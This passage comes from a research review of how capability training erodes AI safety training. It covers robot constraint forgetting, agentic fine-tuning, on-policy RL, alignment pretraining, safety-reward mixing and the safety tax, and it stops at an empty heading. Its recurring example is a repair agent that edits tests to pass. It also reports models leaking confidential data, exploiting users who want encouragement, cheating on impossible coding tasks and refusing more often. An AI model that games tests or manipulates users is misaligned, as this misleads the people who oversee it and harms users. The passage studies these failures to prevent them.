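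With the arm, Safe EWC succeeded in only 14% of attempts, against 88% for PPO+EWC. This was a far larger loss in performance than with the running robots, probably because the researchers used the same penalty weight of five for violations measured on very different scales. The arm's violation is the tilt of the mug in degrees, so a mug lying on its side brings a penalty of 450 (90 times five) at every step, whereas a running robot loses only 5 per step for speeding. The mug also stood between the arm and its goal, and an arm that hardly moves avoids the penalty.

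It is also unclear how much EWC contributed to the success of Safe EWC on HalfCheetah. Adding EWC to plain PPO left forgetting at 0.242, and adding the speeding penalty then reduced it to 0.180. Perhaps a robot that runs more slowly can more easily resume an old gait. The study did not test the penalty without EWC, so the penalty alone might have done as well.

Another version of EWC gave less protection to weights behind high-cost behavior. Its cost on HalfCheetah was almost the same as that of PPO+EWC (6,294 against 6,423). It could selectively preserve what the robot had learned, but its reward, like that of PPO+EWC, included no penalty, so the robot had no incentive to slow down.

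### Losing a skill or losing restraint

Because both studies calculate forgetting from reward or success, their scores don't show whether a robot lost its skill or stopped obeying the speed limit. A robot that stops obeying the limit can even appear to have improved. Suppose a robot obeys the limit and earns a reward of 3,000. It then trains with a missing leg, and when the leg is restored, it ignores the limit and earns 4,000. Its forgetting score is −33%, although it has lost the behavior the developer wanted to keep. A robot that stumbled after the same training would have a high forgetting score even if it never exceeded the limit.

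The total cost isn't enough to answer the question either, because it combines violations from all of training, including those the robot committed while first learning the limit. Measuring the cost with the same task at the end of one stage and again at the start of the next would be more informative.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* shows the cost around some of these changes. CPO's cost jumped when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task came back later. The researchers interpret this as CPO forgetting the constraint. The first jump could equally mean that the arm had never learned to avoid the mug while reaching for a button. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practiced that task. But avoiding the mug takes skill, so the arm may have lost some of that skill rather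 than forgotten the constraint. Safe EWC's cost did not jump, though an arm that seldom finishes its task may also seldom come near the mug.

A speed limit separates the two kinds of loss better, because a robot that has lost its skill will usually be slow. But a robot that has adapted to a missing leg might push too hard when the leg returns and break the limit by accident. Researchers could check for this by briefly retraining the robot with the penalty in place. If the speeding is accidental, it should stop in much less time than the robot first took to learn the limit.

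Both studies applied the penalty or cost limit in every stage or in none, so neither tested what happens when training first includes a constraint and then drops it. The same robots would suit that experiment. With no penalty, Coursey and colleagues' HalfCheetah had a cost of 25,044 when intact, 1,074 without its back leg and 707 without its front leg. A damaged robot is seldom fast enough to break the limit, so it gains little from ignoring it. Researchers could train an intact robot with the penalty, train it without the penalty while it is damaged, and then restore its leg. Any new speeding would be more likely to come from overwriting of the earlier training than from a reward for speeding.

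## What capability training does to a language model's earlier safety training

Developers of language models routinely train a model under a constraint and then drop the constraint, which none of the robot experiments did. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then they or their customers fine-tune it on useful tasks with no safety data.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. According to the summary in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026), a small set of explicitly harmful examples could undo the safety training, and even entirely harmless examples weakened it, though less. Later researchers found similar damage in models fine-tuned to act as agents, but much less after on-policy reinforcement learning, as long as the tasks did not reward violations.

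### Fine-tuning models to act as agents

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on harmless examples of browsing the web and solving tasks by writing code. They also fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on only the code examples. The table gives results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
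|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
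| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but not always because it had lost a safety behavior. On web tasks, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often. Before fine-tuning, Qwen neither refused nor completed 83% of the harmful web tasks, mostly because it wasn't skilled enough at using websites. As its skill improved, that share fell to 30%. Llama's results on code are better evidence that fine-tuning eroded safety behavior, because its refusals almost disappeared while its success on harmless tasks did not change.

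Hahm and colleagues traced the lost refusals to the first few words of a response. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was much more likely to open by starting the task. When the researchers forced every response to begin with "I can't", the fine-tuned model refused all the harmful web tasks. But its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%, and it still refused only 11.1% of the harmful code tasks.

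To find a better opening, the researchers had a language model propose 100 candidates over 20 rounds. They scored each by how many harmless tasks the agent completed and how many harmful tasks it refused, and used the best openings to prompt the next round. The winning openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points. The researchers chose the openings using a few tasks from the same safety benchmarks, so the openings may work less well on other kinds of harm. Still, they didn't change the models' weights, so the fine-tuned models must have kept much of what they needed to refuse.

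Dixit measured a different safety behavior, keeping information confidential. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of tool use at a time, then ran each version 1,000 times in an Anthropic scenario where an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
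| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process, from the records made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful records had also influenced the remaining steps. The three rows above the harmful-record rows apply to developers with good intentions, and leaks there became 1.6 to 3.4 times as common. Broad safety benchmarks worsened by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, so they would not have revealed which data caused the most leaking.

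The leak rates come from one model and one prompt. A thousand runs measure the rate for that prompt fairly precisely but reveal little about other situations. Blackmail stayed below 3% in a related scenario, and the models never schemed in a separate set of tests. Dixit trained the model to imitate records designed to resemble attempts from reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning itself would have done.

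### Why on-policy training forgets less

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained models on one task and tested them on several others, including two sets of safety tests. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | Gain, supervised | Loss, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss, reinforcement |
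|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting, even where it taught the new task better. But the losses are averages, so better mathematics could have offset a drop in refusals.

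The proposed explanation is that on-policy training can only reinforce outputs the model already produces, which keeps it close to its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make this precise with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, the divergence is

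KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the policies are identical, and large when the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model almost never did. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when each output earns either 1 or 0 and certain technical conditions hold, on-policy training ends at the always-successful policy with the smallest divergence from the start.

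If the model can represent any distribution, that policy keeps the successful outputs in their original proportions and drops the failures. Suppose the repair agent uses three honest ways to fix a bug in 30%, 10% and 1% of its attempts, and fails in the other 59%. On-policy training would raise the three shares to about 73%, 24% and 2%, a divergence of 0.89. Fine-tuning the agent to imitate only the rarest fix would give the same perfect score, but a divergence of 4.61.

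Shenfeld and colleagues also found that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting of old ones. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. In the classifier, the amount of change in the weights that mattered for the old task, which elastic weight consolidation penalizes, accounted for only 58%. They measured divergence as KL(π₀ ‖ π), the opposite direction from the one in their theorem, but the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the classifier. The old tasks for the language models tested abilities such as common sense and programming, so the relationship may not hold for refusals.

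Chen and colleagues report that divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. The two teams do agree that the protection comes from on-policy data. When Chen and colleagues removed the explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, forgetting stayed low in most cases. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers it had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A developer who has to use supervised fine-tuning could therefore train the repair agent on its own recent honest repairs and replace them as the agent changes.

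### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that training a language model with verifiable rewards can leave its safety unchanged. These rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Their theorem assumes that each response follows one of a fixed set of paths, and that path r has a fixed probability g(r) of succeeding and s(r) of being safe. Training maximizes the success rate minus β times the divergence from the starting model, where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its start. The best policy then gives path r the probability

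p(r) = p₀(r) × e^(g(r)/β) / Z

where p₀(r) is its starting probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths that succeed more often become more common, whether or not they are safe. The rate of safe responses changes by at most

|Cov(s, e^(g/β))| / E[e^(g/β)]

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same.

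Independence fails for a repair agent that can pass every test by editing the tests, because its unsafe paths succeed more often than its safe ones. Cho and colleagues expect independence to hold with a well-designed reward, such as one that is zero outside the intended tasks. But the formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts that mathematical training won't change the response to a harmful request, which never appears in that training. The theorem leaves out overwriting through shared weights, so only experiments can show how much overwriting occurs.

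Cho and colleagues prove a second limit for cases where success and safety are related, but it guarantees little about safety on hard tasks. They set β at 0.001 or lower, so small that the best policy drops nearly every path that fails. If every path either always or never succeeds, and the starting model succeeds at a rate P, their limit on the change in safety becomes √(1/P − 1). When P is below one half, the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out, because a rate can't change by more than 1.

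Cho and colleagues compared each of eight Qwen2.5 models with the model it was trained from. Six had been trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and two by supervised fine-tuning. On five sets of harmful prompts, the pooled rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

The pooled result includes base models, which had not had the instruction tuning that teaches refusals. One base model gave harmful responses to 63% of the prompts in the largest set, and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning did so for 53% and 38%. These improvements offset losses elsewhere. The next table covers only the instruction-tuned models and the four largest sets of prompts.

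| Model | General prompts (1,000) | Hate speech (178) | Physical safety (100) | Harmful questions (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 14.3% | 10.1% | 27% | 14% |
| After reinforcement learning on code | 14.9% | 10.3% | 28% | 14% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 17.1% | 10.1% | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 9.9% | 6.7% | 16% | 10% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 15.7% | 6.7% | 14% | 12% |
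| After supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 5.6% | 35% | 33% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3% | 20.2% | 29% | 45% |

Reinforcement learning somewhat weakened the 32B model's safety. Its rate on the general prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which chance would not easily explain, but its rates on the other sets barely moved. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the same model's safety much more on most of the sets. The supervised models also learned from different data, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

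Other habits of restraint may be less durable than refusals. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480, while DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning, left 81. Declining to guess differs from refusing a harmful request but resembles a repair agent's honest report that it could not fix a bug. When training rewards only correct answers, "I don't know" gets no reward, so a guess can only help. Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect. It cut a 14B Qwen model's unanswered questions from 1,136 to 102, and the version trained by reinforcement learning left 103.

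### When the reward favors harmful advice

In mathematics and coding exercises, a model usually has nothing to gain from a harmful response. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested what happens when it does. They trained 11 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users in three settings:

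- In Therapy Talk, a therapy chatbot talks with users about existing problems such as heavy drinking.
- In Action Advice, a general chatbot advises users who are thinking of trying something risky for the first time.
- In Political QA, a chatbot answers political questions.

Half the users wanted encouragement or agreement, and the other half wanted sound advice or balance. Another language model played the users and supplied the reward. The researchers measured how much more a model encouraged harmful behavior, or echoed political views, with the first half than with the second.

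Larger models exploited users less in Therapy Talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in Action Advice (+0.81) and Political QA (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. Also describing the users' vulnerability explicitly and removing differences in writing style brought the results close to those of Therapy Talk. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at picking up hints about what a user wants to hear.

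Safety training, rather than model size, protected users from exploitation in Therapy Talk. Two 7B base models exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while 7B chat models exploited them little or not at all.

The settings may also have differed in how closely harm was linked to reward. The degree of harmful encouragement or political agreement accounted for 5% of the variation in reward in Therapy Talk, 29% in Action Advice and 65% in Political QA. Larger models did worse in the two settings where this link was stronger. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the low figure for Therapy Talk may only reflect how few harmful responses the models gave there.

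Testing a model before training did not show how it would behave afterward. The three largest Qwen models all began Therapy Talk with no measurable exploitation, but the 4B model's exploitation rose sharply in the second half of training and exceeded the two smaller models'. Each run included about 1,500 responses to users who would reward encouragement. A response with a 1% chance would come up about 15 times in training, but a developer who sampled 100 responses beforehand would have a 37% chance of missing it.

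Eshuijs and colleagues also say that off-policy training bypasses this protection, but they infer this from other research and did not train any model off-policy. In an earlier experiment with similar settings, Williams and colleagues generated 160 conversations per round and trained on only the ten best and ten worst. One rare harmful conversation that scored well could therefore supply a tenth of the positive examples. This could plausibly bypass the protection even though the model being trained generated the conversations. How a method selects its examples may matter as much as which model generated them.

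### When on-policy training should fail to protect a rule

Staying close to the starting model protects a rule only if the nearest successful policy also follows the rule. Suppose the repair agent earns 1 for fixing the code honestly or for editing the tests, and 0 for anything else. If it starts out fixing the code honestly in a fraction h of its attempts and editing the tests in a fraction v, the nearest policy that always earns 1 edits the tests in a fraction v / (h + v) of its attempts.

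| Honest successes at the start | Edited tests at the start | Edited tests after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 2% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

The same habit of editing tests 2% of the time is a minor problem on small repairs but becomes dominant on very hard ones, because training has so few honest successes to reinforce. Only an agent that never edits tests is safe from this. The outcome is worse if editing tests earns more reward than an honest fix, because training then favors it over every honest alternative.

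Shen's experiments support this, since on-policy training on task reward produced frequent violations even on tasks where the starting model had shown none. *Bait* (2026) cites several other studies in which on-policy training with a harmful reward gradually undid safety training, sometimes more severely than supervised fine-tuning did.

On-policy training can also weaken safety even when it never directly rewards harm. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless factual questions using a search engine. The trained models still refused harmful requests at almost the same rate as before. But when a prompt led them to search before they could refuse, they often sent a series of harmful queries, which scored up to 68.6% lower on safety than the original models' queries under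 the same conditions.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward favored queries that closely matched the user's question, which helps with factual questions but is unsafe when the request is harmful. As in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, safety depended heavily on how the response began, so a test of ordinary refusals would have missed the change. The original models had never learned to search in this way, so part of the problem may be that their safety training did not extend to search queries. That can't be the whole explanation, because query safety kept falling as training went on.

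This training lasted only 200 steps, and each question took a handful of searches, far fewer actions than a large repair would need. Yang and colleagues also added a penalty that lowered the reward when the model's internal activations for a query moved in a direction associated with harmful searches. With this penalty, query safety returned to the level of the original models within 200 steps, with no loss of accuracy on the factual questions. The training data contained no harmful examples.

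## Placing safety training before, among or after capability training

Capability training can weaken a model's safety training, so developers have to decide when to do each. They can do safety training first and hope it lasts, mix it into capability training, or do it last, which may reduce the model's abilities. Researchers have mostly studied these options separately, with different data and tests, so their results can't be used to rank the options.

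### Before: text about well-behaved AI

Safety training can start as early as pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Some of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or seize control. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such descriptions makes a model more likely to behave like those systems.

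The experiment used four models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

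Tice and colleagues then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
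| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test. For each scenario in the middle column, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents describing the right choice, so memorized answers could partly explain the 9% but couldn't explain the 6% as directly.

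All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The early training therefore had a lasting effect, but the later training also included some safety training, with about 150,000 of its 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations concerning safety. Even so, the best model got slightly worse during this stage. Tice and colleagues suspect that the safety conversations addressed the wrong risks, since they mostly covered misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking.

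The documents worked almost as well when added late in pretraining. After fine-tuning, a model trained on them only in the last 1% of its training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model. Average scores on seven ability tests were 2 to 4 percentage points lower with the documents, though some of that may be chance because each model was trained only once.

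Tice and colleagues also report that the effect survived harmless fine-tuning but did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely.

### Why the effect faded in OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a trial of the same idea on a more capable model, a pretrained one about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and left a third alone. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. This stage contained no safety training, which makes it closer to the repair agent's situation.

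On the two-option scenarios, the three copies scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the earlier study. In tests of ordinary conversation, the copies trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In agent tests, which included impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

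The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million if added late | About 340 million tokens |
| Other text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Later training | Fine-tuning and preference training, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety examples |
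| Tests | Two-option scenarios | The same scenarios, plus chat and agent tests |

The choice of tests probably explains more of the difference between the two teams' results than any other factor. Both teams found an effect on the scenarios they had in common, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for realistic agent tasks. A two-option scenario also resembles the written dilemmas that did not predict how often GPT-5.6 would cheat on impossible coding tasks.

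The amount of text looks less important, because 500 million tokens produced most of the benefit in the earlier study. But a model like o4-mini had probably been trained on far more text beforehand, so 340 million tokens would have been a smaller share of its training. OpenAI lists too little data as a possible reason for the result.

It seems more likely that the model's learning from the documents never extended far beyond similar situations than that reinforcement learning overwrote it. On the two-option scenarios, the score of the copy trained on good examples stayed level or fell only slightly as reinforcement learning went on, so the evidence for overwriting is weak. On most of the chat tests, the later training also raised the scores of all three copies, which left less room for the documents to improve them.

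Surprisingly, documents about badly behaved AI sometimes helped. The OpenAI researchers suggest that reading about misbehavior of either kind makes it more salient to the model, which then learns good behavior from fewer examples later. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, their model trained on bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. If this explanation is right, early documents mainly prepare the model for later safety training and would help little without it.

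### Among: rewarding good behavior during reinforcement learning

A developer can reward good behavior alongside task success instead of relying on the text a model was trained on. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used a language model to write conversations in which a good answer depends on one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction. The conversations cover 12 fields, and each conversation has its own grading criteria.

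In one example, a manager wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. This would require updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. The criteria favor the least risky plan that would work, such as updating only a few robots that are charging.

These conversations replaced 5% of the tasks in an otherwise standard course of reinforcement learning. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard tasks. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

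Further versions of the experiment help to explain the result:

- When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better.
- When the 5% left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests.
- When the conversations stayed the same but the reward was for general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly. With the original reward, seven did.

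The health-only result is the most relevant to the repair agent. The model trained only on health conversations cheated less at coding, even though those conversations contain nothing about leaving test files alone. Shen did not find this kind of transfer to a distant task, since penalizing dishonest software checks did not make a model more careful with resources. The last control shows that the model learned from what the developers rewarded, not simply from seeing difficult situations.

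The benefit may be smaller in practice. On 16 tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points. The new model also refused more often than the other model, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain most of the improvement.

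Replacing 5% of the training with conversations about good behavior did not reduce ability. The score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, a surprisingly large gain for such a small change. Honest habits may help with software, but two training runs can also differ by chance. The paper's error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so they can't rule out such differences as the cause of this gain or of the safety results.

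### Whether mixed-in training lasts

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behavior would survive harmful training. They fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far the models' alignment scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training with the 5% mixture |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
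| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behavior | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as intended from the fine-tuning, but they differed in how far the damage spread. Pretraining on good examples had not limited that spread in the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

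However, the comparison model in this test had no reinforcement learning. Any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change, with or without the special conversations, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The test did not include the model that had the same amount of standard training. They did use that model in a different test, which placed an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser before each conversation. Its average score on five health tests fell by 0.251, against 0.119 for the model trained on the mixture. That supports the claim that the special conversations made a difference, but this test measured resistance to an instruction rather than to further training.

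The study also can't show that mixing is the best way to use such conversations. It compared a mixture with no such data at all, which provides evidence for including safety training but little evidence about where to put it. Putting the same conversations in one block at the beginning or end might have worked as well or better.

Mixing has one clear advantage over training only at the start. If hard tasks begin to push a model toward bad behavior, it is still training on examples that reward good behavior. But those examples may not be enough. In Shen's experiments, harmless tasks in the mixture only delayed the learning of profitable violations. Similarly, if safety tasks make up 5% of the mixture, a large reward for editing tests in the other 95% could outweigh their effect.

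### After: the safety tax

Leaving safety training until last avoids the danger that capability training will undo it, unless somebody fine-tunes the model again. The price is that the safety training may now damage the abilities that came before it. Researchers call this loss the safety tax or alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

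tax = ability score before safety training − ability score after

To measure how much capability models lose through safety training, one experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference training. Llama's score for resisting harmful requests rose from 56.6 to 99.9, but its score for following instructions fell 24 points, from 67.3 to 43.3.

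Part of the tax comes from overwriting, this time of other skills by safety updates. Sun and colleagues remove the part of each update that would disturb those skills. They first take small sets of general examples, in this case about helpfulness and truthfulness, and calculate for each set the direction in which a change to the weights would most affect performance. These are the protected directions. If g is the safety update and u₁, u₂ and so on are the protected directions, adjusted to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, the model uses

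g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …

where g·u₁ measures how far the update points along u₁. The remaining update is at right angles to every protected direction, so a small enough step leaves performance on the general examples almost unchanged.

Projection can work better than elastic weight consolidation because it protects the combination of weights that the old task depends on, which consolidation does not. The two-weight model illustrates this. In the case where consolidation did poorly, the old task had the input (0.8, 0.6) and target 1, and the new one had the input (1, 0) and target 0. After the old task, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6. Projection blocks any movement along (0.8, 0.6), so the weights can move only along (0.6, −0.8) or its opposite. Moving along that line until the new task is solved gives the weights 0 and 1.67, which solve both tasks exactly.

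In a large network, the protected directions change as the weights do, so Sun and colleagues recalculated them every 5 steps in preference training and every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning. When they calculated the directions only once, before preference training, factual accuracy was no better than without projection.

The next table compares their method with ordinary safety training and with mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data, which is a form of replay. Higher scores are better.

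| Training | Llama, resisting harmful requests | Llama, following instructions | Qwen, resisting harmful requests | Qwen, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| Safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 95.5 | 51.9 |
| Safety training with general examples | 75.7 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| Safety training with projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 97.1 | 64.0 |

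On Qwen, projection almost eliminated the loss in instruction-following without reducing safety on this test. On Llama, it recovered more than half of the loss but reduced safety somewhat, and a second safety score, based on real user conversations, fell from 59.4 to 45.8. Mixing in general examples also protected ability, but it weakened the safety training considerably more than projection did. Supervised fine-tuning took about four hours with mixing, compared with three with projection and under two with ordinary training.

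The paper's headline figure makes the method look better than these scores do. It is the average percentage change across ten tests, and adding projection raises it from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. But one of the tests is SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which Llama initially scored 1.9%. Projection raised the final score on that test from 0.28% to 3.28%. Because the initial score was so low, this gain of three percentage points accounts for more than the whole rise in the average.

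For the repair agent, a developer could apply the method in reverse, removing from each capability update the part that would change how the agent treats test files. The choice of reference examples would be critical. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness, factual accuracy recovered much less than when they protected truthfulness. Examples from small repairs might similarly fail to protect the agent's behavior in large ones.

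A safety tax may not be inevitable when safety training comes last. These experiments taught safety by imitation and from fixed pairs of responses, and training on data the model did not produce tends to cause more forgetting. Jagadeesh and colleagues used their mixture during reinforcement learning and found no measurable tax. Violations that are already habits will still be hard to correct with safety training at the end, as Shen found with a late penalty.

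### Separate stages or joint training

Direct comparisons of order are rare, but *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared training on two objectives in separate stages with training on both together. One objective was to imitate good answers to instructions. The other was to favor the responses that people had preferred, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training.

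A developer who cares about both wants a low value of

λ × (preference loss) + (1 − λ) × (imitation loss)

where λ is now the weight on preferences and not a penalty. Fernando and colleagues prove that for some sets of data, a model that finishes preference training before it starts imitation stays a fixed distance from the best possible value, whatever λ is and however long each stage lasts.

Their simplest remedy is to choose the objective at random before every step, picking preferences with probability λ, so that each step improves the combined objective on average. After T steps, the distance from the best value is at most proportional to log T / √T, which shrinks toward zero. Going from 10,000 steps to a million cuts that limit by a factor of almost seven. The forgetting here is caused by staying with one objective for too long, not by switching between objectives.

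A second version checks which objective is further from its best value and trains on that one. When Fernando and colleagues checked only once every 1,000 steps, the model swung between the objectives and ended further from a good balance. So training that alternates between objectives in long blocks can have much the same problem as training in two separate stages.

The theorem covers the worst case, so the paper also reports results from training Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to the one in the preference data, for three ways of dividing the training.

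| Method | Mostly imitation | Equal | Mostly preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Both objectives at every step | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Random choice at each step | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Choice by largest remaining gap | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Joint training did much better in every case. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by at most about 3 points. Training on both objectives at every step took up to 58% more time, while the alternating methods added little time.

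These results favor mixing small repairs and their penalty into the repair agent's later training. But neither objective studied here rewarded breaking a rule. If one objective rewards passing tests by any means, even the best compromise between the two may include editing some tests.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the question of order by averaging a model's weights from before and after a training stage. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, this recovered much of the lost ability but undid part of the safety gain. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging models did not reduce forgetting, even in a simple case with two models.

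### The orders developers choose

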